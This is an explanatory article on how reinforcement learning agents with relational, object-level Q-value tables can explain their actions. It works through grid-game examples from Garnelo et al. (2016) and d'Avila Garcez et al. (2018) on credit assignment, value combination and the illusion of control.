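# Explaining reinforcement learning actions through relational and object-level value functions

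## Values, objects and relations in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Many agents estimate how much reward will follow from each available action and take the action with the highest estimate. These estimates determine which action the agent takes, but they don't explain why one action scored higher than another. Some agents, however, describe their situation as a set of objects and the relations between them, and estimate a separate value for each object and relation. A person can then see which object made an action attractive by looking at the same values the agent used to choose it. The quality of this explanation depends on how the agent learned the values, how it combined them, and what its designers let it treat as an object.

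### States, rewards and Q-values

In *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016) built several versions of a simple grid game in which the agent, drawn as a plus sign, moves up, down, left or right. Reaching a cross earns +1, reaching a circle earns −1, and either object disappears on contact. One cross and one circle are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the cross is two cells to the right of the agent, the circle is in the cell directly above the agent, and the game ends when the agent reaches the cross.

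The state is the information the agent has about its situation when it chooses an action, which here is the positions of the agent, the cross and the circle. An action is one of the four moves. The reward is the number the game returns after each action, which is 0 for a move onto an empty cell. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives s steps from now by γ to the power s. With γ = 0.9, a cross reached on the agent's second move is worth 0.9 now, and one reached on its fourth move is worth 0.729.

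The Q-value is the discounted sum of future rewards an agent expects if it takes a given action now and then follows a given policy. Suppose the agent plays as well as possible after its first move. Moving right earns no immediate reward but lets the agent reach the cross on its second move, so its Q-value is 0.9. Moving left or down delays the cross until the fourth move, so each has a Q-value of 0.729. Moving up also delays the cross until the fourth move and hits the circle for −1, so its Q-value is −1 + 0.729 = −0.271. The agent moves right because that action has the highest Q-value.

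A Q-value depends on both the action and the policy the agent follows afterwards. If the agent moved at random after its first step, "right" would be worth less than 0.9, even though the board and the move are the same. Any explanation based on a Q-value therefore assumes something about what the agent will do later. This assumption is fairly harmless when the agent plays optimally, because a task can have several optimal policies but only one set of optimal Q-values, as Watkins and Dayan (1992) point out in *Q-Learning*. After a move down, for instance, the agent has more than one shortest route to the cross, and the value is 0.729 whichever it takes.

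### How Q-learning estimates the values

The agent does not start with these numbers, and it has no map of the game from which to calculate them. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, builds them from experience. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After every move it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

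Here s is the state, a the action taken, r the reward received and s′ the state that followed. The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence.

For example, early in training on the toy game, with α = 0.5, the entry for "right" in the starting state is 0.2. The agent has already learned from earlier games that stepping onto an adjacent cross is worth 1. It now moves right, receives 0, and lands next to the cross, where its best entry is 1. The new estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is 0.7 above the old entry. Half of that gap is 0.35, so the entry rises to 0.55. It rises to 0.725 on the next visit and continues to approach 0.9. In this way, value spreads backwards from the cell beside the cross to cells further away.

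Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to the optimal Q-values with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely, rewards are bounded, and the learning rates shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. The proof applies only to values stored in a look-up table, and the method may not converge correctly when they are stored in other ways.

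They add that, early in learning, the Q-values may not accurately reflect the policy that they imply. The 0.55 above is an example, because an agent that always took its highest-valued move would by then earn 0.9 from that position. The entry is an unfinished estimate and would mislead someone who read it as the agent's prospects. Learners also take some actions at random, to keep trying alternatives; Garnelo and colleagues set the rate at 10% during training. The values do not explain why the agent took those random actions.

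### Why a deep Q-network offers no reason

On a five-by-five board, the agent, the cross and the circle can stand in 13,800 layouts (25 × 24 × 23), and the table needs four entries for each. It treats two layouts as unrelated even if one is just the other shifted one cell to the left. A video game has too many possible screens for a table.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network. According to Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, neural networks were then reputed to be too slow and inaccurate to be useful in games. The input is the last four screens, converted to grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. The network needs several screens because a single one does not show which way a ball is moving. Two layers of small pattern detectors slide across the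 images, a layer of 256 units combines their results, and a final layer outputs a Q-value for each of the game's 4 to 18 valid actions. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its output and the same target as in Q-learning, the reward plus the discounted best value of the next state. The designers supplied no game-specific information, and the network outperformed earlier methods on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three.

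If such a network played the toy game perfectly, it would output 0.9, 0.729, 0.729 and −0.271 for the starting position. These numbers only rank the moves. The −0.271 for "up" might come from a penalty now and a gain later, or from a single small penalty with nothing after it, and the output would be the same. The look-up table has the same defect, because anyone can inspect every entry but none shows why a move has its value.

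The network adds a long calculation between pixels and output, in which no unit carries a label such as "circle". Garnelo and colleagues count this opacity among the main shortcomings of deep reinforcement learning and write that it is typically difficult to extract a chain of reasons that a human could follow. The Atari network's Q-values are also harder to interpret because Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. The Q-values therefore do not measure points in the game or distinguish large rewards from small ones.

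### Objects, classes and relations

An agent can avoid some of this if its state is made up of units larger than pixels. An object is a unit in the agent's description of the world that has attributes, such as position and shape, and keeps its identity from one moment to the next. An object class is a set of objects that the agent treats as behaving alike, such as all circles in a game. A relation is a statement about two or more objects that is either true or false, such as "the circle is next to the agent", or takes one of a few values, such as "the cross lies n cells to the right of the agent" on a small board.

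The choice of action often depends on how objects relate to each other. In Breakout, an Atari game, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in play. If the paddle is at column 60 and the ball is at column 40, the player has to compare the two positions to know which way to move, because neither is enough alone. In *Relational Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, van Otterlo notes more generally that common learning methods group situations whose measurements are close together, whereas in many problems the regularity lies in how the parts of a situation relate to each other. These methods can still learn such problems, but they need a lot of resources to do so.

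Relations also make the learning problem smaller. On the five-by-five board, the cross can be in only 80 positions relative to the agent, and what the agent learns about a cross "two cells to the right" applies wherever the two are on the board.

However, a rule that mentions a relation may still apply only to named objects. "If the paddle is right of the ball, move left" covers one paddle and one ball, so a second ball requires another rule, which someone has to write or the agent has to learn. A rule with a variable, "for any object X that the paddle must catch, if the paddle is right of X, move left", covers both balls. Van Otterlo gives a logical version of this with a book on a table. A description limited to named objects has to list every possibility (book 1 is on the table, or book 2 is, and so on). With a variable, the list becomes "there is an x such that x is a book on the table",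 however many books there are. A description without variables must also fix the number of objects, put them in an order, and include every possible relation as a separate statement, so "left of" alone takes 90 statements for ten objects.

A player also needs the mirror rule, "if the paddle is left of X, move right". Because both rules apply to any ball, they give opposite moves when there is one ball on each side of the paddle. The player then has to weigh one ball against the other, and can do so by assigning a value to each.

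The idea is older than the deep Q-network. Sašo Džeroski, Luc De Raedt and Hendrik Blockeel presented relational reinforcement learning in 1998, and a journal article followed in 2001. The method combined Q-learning with relational regression trees, which store values at the end of a series of logical tests. In the 2000s other researchers modelled the environment itself, using classes of objects and rules for what happens when those objects meet. In 2016 Garnelo and colleagues proposed deep symbolic reinforcement learning, in which a neural network finds the objects in the image and the agent learns a value function for each pair of object types.

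Explanation was mostly a by-product of this work. Van Otterlo argues for relations largely because they make descriptions compact and allow knowledge to be reused in related tasks. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) likewise places relational reinforcement learning among the fields that mainly aim for performance and generalisation, and adds that the relations an agent relies on can also explain its behaviour.

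### A sum of parts or a list of tests

Values over objects and relations yield explanations in two forms. One is a sum of component values, where a component value is the part of a Q-value assigned to one object, one pair of object types or one kind of reward. For the toy game the sums look like this:

| Move | Part from the cross | Part from the circle | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
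| Left | 0.729 | 0 | 0.729 |
| Down | 0.729 | 0 | 0.729 |
| Up | 0.729 | −1 | −0.271 |

The value is −0.271 because moving up still leads to the cross, but the circle subtracts more than the cross adds. The two parts in each row sum exactly to the total because both assume the same later moves. When an agent learns each part separately, the parts don't automatically share that assumption.

The other form is a list of relational tests that leads to one value. The first test is whether the move leads onto a circle. If it doesn't, the next is whether it leads to a cell beside a cross, and if it does, the value is 0.9. "Up" leads onto a circle, so the list stops at the first test with a value of −0.271. Each value belongs to the whole combination of answers and isn't divided between cross and circle. However, the list states the conditions under which the value holds, which the sum leaves out.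 For example, the table gives 0.9 as the cross's part without showing that the cross is two cells away.

### Faithful and post-hoc explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the computation that produced the action. Suppose a spectator sees the agent go right and says it was getting away from the circle. That explanation is plausible but wrong for this agent, which preferred right to left because of the distance to the cross. The circle contributes 0 to "right", "left" and "down", so it explains only why the agent did not go up.

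An explanation is faithful if it matches what the agent computed, even if the agent computed something false. For example, if bad luck in training had left a cross with a wrongly negative value, "it avoided the cross because it expected a loss" would be a faithful explanation of a mistake. Such an explanation is useful to someone trying to find the mistake.

A post-hoc explanation is produced for an already trained agent by a method that plays no part in choosing the agent's actions. Saulières, who reviews more than 250 papers, contrasts it with an intrinsic explanation, where the policy is interpretable by design. One common post-hoc method trains a second, simpler policy, such as a decision tree, to imitate the opaque one, and presents the simpler policy as the explanation. A post-hoc explanation can be faithful, but researchers have to verify this. A tree may choose the same action as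 the original policy in every tested position but use a different process to do so, in which case it predicts the agent's behaviour well but misdescribes how the agent decides.

Component values and relational tests have an advantage as explanations because the agent uses them to choose its actions. But they are faithful only to the part of the agent that works with objects. In Garnelo and colleagues' agent, a neural network first sorts the shapes on the screen into types. If the network mistook a circle for a cross, the agent would move right and lose a point. The values would correctly give "there is a cross to the right" as its reason for moving, but they would not reveal the network's mistake.

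## One value function for each pair of object types

Garnelo and colleagues designed their agent in response to weaknesses of the deep Q-network. In *Deep Learning*, an overview of his own research, Shanahan recalls that when his laboratory ran the network, it learned to play Breakout decently within a couple of hours. But it needed tens of thousands of games to reach any competence, while a person needs a few dozen, and changing the colours or sizes of the objects in effect gave it a new task. Shanahan had abandoned symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs reason with language-like statements about the world, roughly a decade before. He returned to it because a description in terms of objects and relations applies to many different screens.

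The 2016 agent has to find its own symbols, which people wrote by hand in older symbolic programs. First, a neural network picks out the objects on the screen. A tracking procedure then follows them from frame to frame and records their relative positions. Finally, Q-learning attaches values to these positions, with a separate table for each pair of object types. A person reads these tables to look for the agent's reasons.

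### From pixels to objects

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers and learns to rebuild the image from them. It needs no labels, because the original image is the correct answer. Garnelo and colleagues trained one on 5,000 randomly generated pictures of crosses, circles and plus signs on a plain background. The program locates objects by how strongly the pattern detectors in the autoencoder's middle layer respond.

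The program keeps a point of the compressed image only if the strongest detector response there exceeds a threshold. Ideally this leaves one point per object. To compare two objects, the program adds up the squared differences between each detector's responses at their two points. If the total is below a second threshold, the objects get the same type. An object that matches no existing type gets a new type.

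The output is a list of positions and type numbers, for instance an object of type 1 at the centre and one of type 2 above it. Nothing in the program connects type 2 with the word "cross", so a reader has to look at the screen to see which shape each number refers to. This is easy in a game with three shapes, but a little harder if the network gives one shape different types at different places on the screen. Garnelo Abellanas (2021), the paper's first author, mentions that this can happen in the doctoral thesis *Incorporating Prior Knowledge Into Deep Neural Networks Without Handcrafted Features*.

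The prototype's list of objects is clean partly because the images are plain. The threshold for types was also chosen by hand, and the autoencoder was trained before the agent began to play, so rewards never corrected it. Shanahan writes that a system has to be differentiable from end to end to exploit the power of deep learning. In such a system, training can calculate how a small change to any weight would alter the final output, and adjust every part together. He reports that getting one to learn descriptions with the right structure was not easy in practice.

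### Following objects and recording relations

A list of objects for each frame doesn't show which object in one frame is the same as which object in the next. The program scores each possible match with three terms:

L = w₁ · 1/(1 + d) + w₂ · T + w₃ · 1/(1 + ΔN)

Here d is the distance between the old object and the new one. T is the probability, learned from earlier frames, that an object of the first type turns into one of the second. ΔN is the difference between the two objects' neighbour counts. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are set by hand.

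Suppose the agent, a plus sign, stands directly to the left of a cross and moves one cell further left. In the new frame, the plus sign and the cross are both one cell from where the agent was, so the distance term is 1/2 for each. Only the type term distinguishes them, because plus signs have almost always remained plus signs. The program also has a type 0, meaning "non-existent". When the agent collects a cross, the program represents the cross's disappearance as a change from its own type to type 0.

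The program then replaces absolute positions with relative ones, recorded only for objects within a certain distance of each other. According to Garnelo Abellanas, an agent in the middle of the board sees just over 34% of it, which corresponds to a radius of about a third of the board's width. If 14 objects are scattered at random, about five will be in range at the start. The limit keeps the tables small, but it rests on the assumption that nearby relations matter more than distant ones. Garnelo and colleagues concede that this is not always true even in their game, and that the agent can settle on a suboptimal policy. A cross outside the radius does not affect the agent's decision, so it cannot be given as a reason for it.

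The original agent's state is a change between two frames, such as a cross going from three cells above the agent to two. It leaves out relations that do not change. Only the agent moves in this game, so the state leaves out every pair of stationary objects.

d'Avila Garcez, Dutra and Alonso (2018), in *Towards Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Common Sense*, rebuilt the agent in a simpler form. They gave it the types and positions of the objects directly and used only the current relative position as the state. The agent and three other objects make six pairs, and they kept the three pairs that include the agent. Their version is easier to follow by hand, and the worked example below uses its description of the state.

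### One table for each pair of types

Garnelo and colleagues trained a separate Q-table for each pair of object types. A single table covering all the relations on the board would need an entry for every combination of them, and the agent would rarely visit most combinations. The toy game needs one table for the agent and crosses and another for the agent and circles. On a five-by-five board, each table covers 80 relative positions and four moves, so it has 320 entries. The two tables have 640 entries in total, compared with 55,200 for a single table that lists every layout of the agent, one cross and one circle.

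The agent also learns faster because all crosses share a table. If three crosses are in range, a single move provides three pieces of evidence about how a cross's position affects the value of that move. Sharing a table assumes that objects that look alike behave alike, which the paper describes as one of its built-in common-sense expectations.

Each table learns by the Q-learning rule, applied to one pair of types. In standard form, the update for types i and j is:

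Qⁱʲ(sⁱʲ, a) ← Qⁱʲ(sⁱʲ, a) + α · ( r + γ · max Qⁱʲ(s′ⁱʲ, a′) − Qⁱʲ(sⁱʲ, a) )

The state sⁱʲ is now only the relation between one object of type i and one of type j, and s′ⁱʲ is their relation after the move. The other symbols mean the same as in ordinary Q-learning.

The paper prints the bracket differently, as r + γ · ( max Qⁱʲ(s′ⁱʲ, a′) − Qⁱʲ(sⁱʲ, a) ), so the discount also multiplies the old entry. This changes the values on which the table settles. If a cross is directly above the agent and the discount is 0.9, moving up earns 1 and the cross vanishes, so the next value is 0. The standard rule stops changing the entry when it reaches 1, while the printed rule stops when 1 − 0.9 · Q = 0, which is at about 1.11. If the cross is two cells above, moving up earns nothing yet, and the printed rule stops only when the entry equals the next value, which is again 1.11. The same holds for moving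 down, because the agent can still come back for the cross. Once the table had settled, every move would have the same value however far it led from the cross, and the agent would have no reason to take the short route.

The printed bracket is therefore probably a mistake. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues restate the rule with the standard bracket, although Garnelo Abellanas repeats the printed one in her thesis. All values below come from the standard rule.

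Splitting the table means the agent is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy for the whole game, as d'Avila Garcez and colleagues point out. Watkins and Dayan's proof that Q-learning finds the optimal values assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A state that describes only the agent and one cross does not meet this condition on a board with other objects. The agent may still learn the best policy for each small task, such as reaching a cross, and it may do so quickly because such tasks are short and recur often.

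### Choosing an action and reading it back

To choose a move, the agent takes each object in range and looks up its relation in the table for that pair of types. It then adds up the values for each action across these objects and takes the action with the largest sum. The agent learns values for pairs of types, but each object in range contributes separately to the sum.

In this example, a cross (+1) is two cells above the agent and a circle (−1) is one cell to its right. This is the earlier layout with the two directions swapped and the same discount of 0.9, so the same totals appear, but they now come from two tables that the agent learned separately. Each table receives only the rewards from its own kind of object, whereas in the original agent every table received every reward, which can distort the values.

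The cross table converges to the same values as in the earlier layout. Moving up leads straight to the cross and is worth 0.9, and any other first move leaves the cross three moves away and is worth 0.729.

In the circle table, the entry for moving right is −1, because moving onto the circle gives a reward of −1 and removes the circle. The other entries are 0, because after any other move the agent can keep avoiding the circle.

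| Table | Relation | Up | Left | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and cross | Cross two cells up | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Agent and circle | Circle one cell right | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.729 | −0.271 |

The agent moved up because a cross lay two cells above it. Going straight there was worth 0.9, while any other first move would have delayed the cross and reduced its value to 0.729. The agent rejected the move to the right because a circle lay there, and the loss of 1 was greater than the 0.729 still to come from the cross. The circle did not affect the choice between up, left and down.

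One can check such an explanation by removing or adding an object and repeating the sum. Without the circle, the agent would still move up. Without the cross, up, left and down would tie at 0. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues had their agents break such ties at random. If a second circle stood directly below the agent, the agent would look up "circle one cell down" in the same circle table, and the sum for moving down would fall to −0.271. The agent would need no new training for this if it had encountered a circle in that position before.

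Garnelo and colleagues write that their agent's decisions come with a "humanly-comprehensible chain of justifications". In their example, an agent moves up towards a positive object, and they say the Q-function for the agent and that object will assign positive reward to going up. In the worked example, a positive entry alone doesn't explain the move, because the cross table has positive entries for all four moves. Even the move directly away from the cross has one, since the agent can always turn round and collect the cross later. The agent goes up because that move has the highest entry.

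The word "chain" does fit the tables in one sense, because a person can trace an entry back to the reward behind it. The 0.9 for moving up comes from the 1 for a cross directly above, which is the reward for collecting the cross. The 0.729 for moving left can be traced back to the same reward through 0.81, 0.9 and 1, the best entries for a cross three, two and one moves away.

The abstract also describes the agent as acquiring "symbolic rules", which is a generous description of tables that contain numbers for particular relations and actions. A reader might infer the rule "go towards crosses" after noticing that, wherever the cross is, the action with the highest entry moves the agent closer to it. The reader has to inspect many entries to be sure of the rule, and it may fail for positions that the agent has seldom visited.

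D'Avila Garcez and colleagues showed how much the unvisited positions can matter. They trained several agents on a small layout with one positive and one negative object, raised the penalty for the negative object to 10, and moved the agents to new layouts. In one of these, both agents with separate pair values collected the negative object before the positive one in every game. During training the agents had never moved up from below a negative object, so they had not learned that this move was bad.

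If the tables start at 0, someone reading them in that position would see that the negative object doesn't lower the value of moving up, which accurately explains the agent's choice. But in the worked example, moves that the agent has tried and found harmless also have a value of 0, so a reader can't tell from the value alone whether a move is harmless or untried. Recording how often the agent had tried each entry would distinguish the two.

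### How well the agent played

Garnelo and colleagues tested the agent on four variants of their game. Two contained only circles, which the agent had to avoid, and two contained both circles and crosses. In one variant of each kind, the objects were in the same positions in every game, and in the other their positions were random. According to Garnelo Abellanas, the fixed games had 16 objects on a four-by-four grid, and the random games had 14 because more would have overlapped too often.

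Twenty agents trained separately for up to 1,000 epochs of 100 moves each. After every tenth epoch, each agent was tested on ten games for 200 moves. In all four variants, the average score rose during the first few hundred epochs and then levelled off.

The games with both kinds of object also had a second measure, the share of collected objects that were crosses. An agent that collects ten crosses and nine circles scores 1, the same as an agent that collects only one cross, although only the second seems to tell the shapes apart. The share is about 53% for the first and 100% for the second. The score also penalises an agent that gets stuck among circles because it cannot see far enough to find a way out. The share excludes that problem and shows how the agent treats the objects it reaches.

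Agents that collect objects without regard to type should score about 50% on this measure, and that is where training began. The approximate results after training were:

| Trained on | Tested on | Agent with pair tables | Deep Q-network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | Fixed grid | 70% | 100% |
| Random layouts | Random layouts | 70% | 50% |
| Fixed grid | Random layouts | 70% | 50% |

The deep Q-network was clearly better on the fixed grid. It learned that moving diagonally downwards led only to crosses, and it repeated this route in every game. A fixed route doesn't help when the objects' positions change between games, and on random layouts the network did no better than chance after 1,000 epochs. The agent with pair tables had an effective policy on random layouts after about 200 epochs. Its tables record what to do about a cross or circle at a given relative position, so a new layout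 is mostly a new combination of familiar relations.

The last row of the table shows a transfer test, in which the agents trained only on the fixed grid and were then tested on random layouts. The agent with pair tables did slightly worse than when it had trained on random layouts, possibly because some relative positions seldom occur on a regular grid and their entries were poorly learned. The authors suspect that the deep Q-network might eventually learn the random game with enough training on it, but would never learn it from the grid alone. They had not run the experiment long enough to confirm this.

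The comparison of learning speed slightly favours the authors' agent, because the learning curves leave out the 5,000 images, equal to 50 epochs of play, on which its autoencoder had already been trained. They argue that this training is needed only once for all variants of the game. Even with 50 epochs added, the agent learned the random game much faster than the network, which had not learned it at all by the end.

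The 70% deserves more caution. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues warn that a share can make a very conservative agent look good even if it collects few objects, and argue that researchers should report the total score too. Garnelo and colleagues gave only the share when they compared their agent with the deep Q-network. In the transfer test, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues' simplified version averaged only 15%, largely because it collected nothing in many runs, but it still had a higher total score than an ordinary Q-learning agent. Since their version left out several parts of the original, the 15% does not refute the 70%. It doesn't confirm it either, and they copied the 70% in their own comparison from the 2016 paper.

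### What the experiments left untested

All these figures measure how the agent plays, and Garnelo and colleagues did not test the explanations. Their case for transparency is a short passage in the discussion, which uses the example of the imagined agent that moves up towards a positive object.

The paper does not report any attempt to diagnose the agent's mistakes from the tables, which would have been a good way to begin testing the explanations. At 70%, three of every ten objects the agent collected were circles. Someone could have paused the game whenever the agent was about to step onto a circle and read the tables. The circle table might have held a wrong value for that move, the crosses nearby might have outweighed a correct one, or the program might have given the circle the wrong type. Each fault needs a different repair, and the deep Q-network's four outputs would not help anyone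 tell them apart. If people had been able to identify these faults from the tables, that would have been evidence that the explanations were useful.

D'Avila Garcez and colleagues did not use the tables this way either. When a modified version of the agent did well on random layouts, they wrote that it "must have learned" sub-tasks such as moving up if a positive object is above. They inferred this from the agent's performance, although they could have checked it directly in the tables.

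## Assigning rewards to objects and combining their values

The tables mislead even a careful reader if a number in them came from the wrong object. Garnelo and colleagues had their agent apply each reward to every table in use at that moment, whichever object the agent had touched. Suppose a cross is directly above the agent and a circle is directly to its right. The agent moves up onto the cross and earns 1. This reward correctly updates the cross table's entry for "cross one cell up, move up", but it also updates the circle table's entry for "circle one cell right, move up". With a learning rate of 0.5 and all circle entries at 0, that circle entry rises to 0.5.

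The next time the agent has a circle on its right and no cross in range, the circle's value of 0.5 makes the sum favour moving up. An explanation based on the tables would faithfully give the circle as the reason for the move, even though circles never bring a gain and the 0.5 came from a cross that is no longer there.

Some of this error averages out because uninvolved objects also pick up the penalties that circles cause elsewhere. But an agent that plays better than chance touches more crosses than circles, so the entries of uninvolved objects still drift upwards. On a fixed grid, the same cross may also be next to the same circle in every game. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues compare the problem to chess, where crediting a win to pieces that took no part in the checkmate may be counter-productive. They also constructed an example with wrongly assigned rewards and found that the agent performed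 poorly, but they give no figures.

### Crediting only the object the agent touched

Their fix uses the relative positions that the tables already store. For an agent at (x, y) and an object at (x′, y′), the relative position is (x − x′, y − y′), which equals (0, 0) only when the agent is on the object. After a move that brings no reward or penalty, the agent updates the entries for all objects by the usual Q-learning rule. After a move that brings a reward or penalty, it updates only the entry for the object it has just reached. In the example above, the reward goes to the cross table and the circle entry stays at 0.

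The rule works only if rewards come from contact. In Space Invaders, where the player shoots enemies from a distance, the ship and the enemy never share a position, so the rule would not assign the points for a hit to any table. The rule also discards some useful evidence. If the agent has only moved up beside a circle when there was a cross to collect, the circle table has no information about that move.

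*Credit assignment in multiple goal embodied visuomotor behavior* (Rothkopf and Ballard, 2010) solves the same problem without a contact test. Its simulated walker has separate modules for staying on the sidewalk, picking up litter and avoiding obstacles, but receives only one total reward. Each module can estimate its own share by subtracting the sum of the other active modules' estimates from the total.

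Rothkopf and Ballard found that this method learns better when the combination of modules varies, although researchers usually regard such variation as a complication. If the litter and obstacle modules always ran together and the total was 3, any split adding up to 3 would fit. But if the litter module sometimes ran alone and the total was then 2, the obstacle module's share would have to be 1.

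### How the repaired agent played

D'Avila Garcez and colleagues call their repaired agent Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Common Sense. It also makes a second change to their simplified version of the 2016 agent, giving nearby objects more weight when it chooses a move. Most of their results measure the two changes together. They also tested each change alone, and report that each improved performance but only the combination reached the highest levels.

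Their first experiment used a single positive object on boards of three sizes. Ordinary Q-learning needed many more moves as the board grew, while the common-sense agent learned much faster. The version without the repairs did about as well. This makes sense because with one object there is no uninvolved object to credit and no values to combine.

The differences appeared on boards with both kinds of object. On the fixed grid, over 90% of the objects that the common-sense agent collected were positive, and its 10% of random moves kept it from reaching 100%. On random layouts it was the only agent in their experiments to learn an effective policy. In the transfer test, agents trained on the fixed grid then played on random layouts without further learning or random exploration:

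| Agent | Share of collected objects that were positive | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense agent | Nearly 100% | Measured in 2018 |
| Simplified version of the 2016 agent | 15% | Measured in 2018 |
| Original 2016 agent | 70% | Copied from the 2016 paper |
| Deep Q-network | 50% | Copied from the 2016 paper |

The copied figures come from a harder version of the task, in which the 2016 agent had to recognise the shapes itself and could see only part of the board. The 2018 games also stopped once the agent had collected all the positive objects, and continuing to play after that can only lower an agent's share.

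The comparison between 15% and nearly 100% is fairer, because both agents played under the same conditions. But the size of the gap may be partly due to the learning rate, which d'Avila Garcez and colleagues set to 1, so that each update completely replaces the old entry. This suits a game without chance, where the same move in the same state always has the same result. When every table receives every reward, though, the result also depends on objects that the table leaves out, and an uninvolved object's entry reflects only the most recent outcome. A lower rate would have averaged over these outcomes and might have helped the unrepaired agent.

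### Moves the agent never tried

Neither change helps with a move the agent never made in training, so the common-sense agent, like the simplified version, still collected the negative object first in the unfamiliar layout described earlier.

In a second layout of the toy game, for example, the cross is again two cells above the agent, but the circle is now between them. Suppose the circle table started at 0 and the agent has never moved up with a circle directly above it. The cross table gives 0.9 for moving up and the circle table gives 0, so the sum is 0.9, the highest of the four moves. The agent loses 1 on its first step up, but an explanation based on these values would be that up leads straight to the cross and the circle does no harm. Giving nearby objects more weight makes no difference, because the circle's value stays 0 under any weighting.

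D'Avila Garcez and colleagues attribute the failure to Q-learning, which assigns values to state-action pairs. An agent can learn that moving right onto a negative object is bad without learning anything about moving up onto one. A single value for touching a circle from any direction would have carried over to the new layout. The ordinary Q-learning agent only moved at random there, but it still scored better than the two agents with pair values.

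### Three ways of combining the values

Now suppose that training is complete, so the circle table correctly gives −1 for moving up. The agent still has to turn two sets of values into one choice. In the formulas below, Qₖ(sₖ, a) is the value of action a for object k, sₖ is that object's position relative to the agent, and dₖ is its distance from the agent. The simplest rules choose the action a with the highest score on one of these measures:

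- Plain sum: Σₖ Qₖ(sₖ, a)
- Largest single value: maxₖ Qₖ(sₖ, a)
- Sum divided by squared distance: Σₖ Qₖ(sₖ, a) / dₖ²

The 2016 agent uses the plain sum, and the common-sense agent divides by squared distance. In the second layout the rules give these scores:

| Move | Plain sum | Largest single value | Sum divided by squared distance | True Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.775 | −0.1 |
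| Left | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.182 | 0.729 |
| Right | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.182 | 0.729 |
| Down | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.182 | 0.590 |

The last column gives values under the best possible play with both objects on the board. After moving left or right, the agent can walk round the circle and reach the cross on its fourth move, for a value of 0.729. After moving down, it has to come back up before walking round, so it reaches the cross on its sixth move, for a value of 0.590. None of the three rules reflects this difference.

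Choosing the action with the largest single value leads to a worse mistake, because it sends the agent straight onto the circle. The cross's 0.9 is the highest value for moving up, so the circle's −1 has no effect. A penalty can never be the largest value while another object offers a gain. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues reject this rule because it ignores lower values that may still be relevant. Its explanations are faithful and very short, since they name one object ("the agent went up to reach the cross"). Adding that the agent had accepted the loss from the circle would be unfaithful, because the circle played no part in the decision.

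The plain sum does take the circle into account, and its explanation lists what every object contributed to each move. But the sum treats values from different tables as if they were on the same scale. According to *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, agents that add values perform worse when their parts measure reward on incomparable scales, so designers may have to modify separately written parts before combining them. The toy game avoids this problem because a cross and a circle both count for one point.

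Dividing by squared distance can change the order of the moves when near and far objects lie in different directions, though it doesn't in the second layout. Suppose there is a cross next to the agent on the left and two more crosses four and five cells to its right, and the game lasts until the agent has collected all three. The plain sum is 2.195 for moving right and 2.122 for moving left, so the agent walks away from the cross beside it. Moving left is better, because the most the agent can actually earn after moving right is 1.734. With the distance rule, the scores are 1.058 for left and 0.882 for right, so the agent takes the nearest cross first.

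These scores are harder to explain than a plain sum because they are no longer amounts of expected reward. The discount factor has already reduced the value of a distant cross, and the division reduces it again. In the second layout, the cross adds 0.9 / 4 = 0.225 to the score for moving up. Its table entry is 0.9, but giving that as its contribution would overstate how much it counted. A faithful explanation has to include the weights, for instance by adding that the circle counted four times as heavily because it was half as far away.

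### The illusion of control

In the second layout, the plain sum for down is 0.729 because it adds values from two different policies. The cross table's value of 0.729 is for a policy in which the agent comes back up and goes straight to the cross, through the circle's cell. The circle table's value of 0 is for a policy in which the agent stays out of that cell. Each value is correct for its own policy, which would be best if only that table's object mattered. But the agent can follow only one policy, and after going down, no policy can both reach the cross on the fourth move and avoid the circle.

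This error is called the illusion of control. Cobo, Isbell and Thomaz (2013), in *Object Focused Q-learning for Autonomous Agents*, argue that adding Q-values defined for different policies makes no sense, because the agent cannot follow several policies at once.

The error affects how the agent plays. If it breaks ties at random, it moves down a third of the time. From there, moving up has the highest summed value, so the agent returns to where it started. Moving left or right can also lead back to the start, because the next step has another false tie, at 0.81, between continuing round the circle and stepping back. With these detours, the agent can expect only about 0.53 from the starting position. Someone who asked why it went down would be told that the cross was worth 0.729 and the circle carried no penalty, which accurately describes the calculation but misstates the agent's prospects.

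Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, show where the error enters the mathematics. Each separately learned value includes the best next value for its own object. In a game without chance, adding the values therefore gives the left side of this inequality, where r is the total reward and the maxima run over the next action a′:

r + γ · Σₖ max Qₖ(s′ₖ, a′) ≥ r + γ · max Σₖ Qₖ(s′ₖ, a′)

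The left side uses each object's own best next action, while the right side uses one action for all the objects. The two sides are equal only if one action is best for every object, and otherwise the left side is too high. In the second layout, the conflict comes two moves after the agent goes down. The agent is then back below the circle, where up is the best move for the cross and the worst for the circle.

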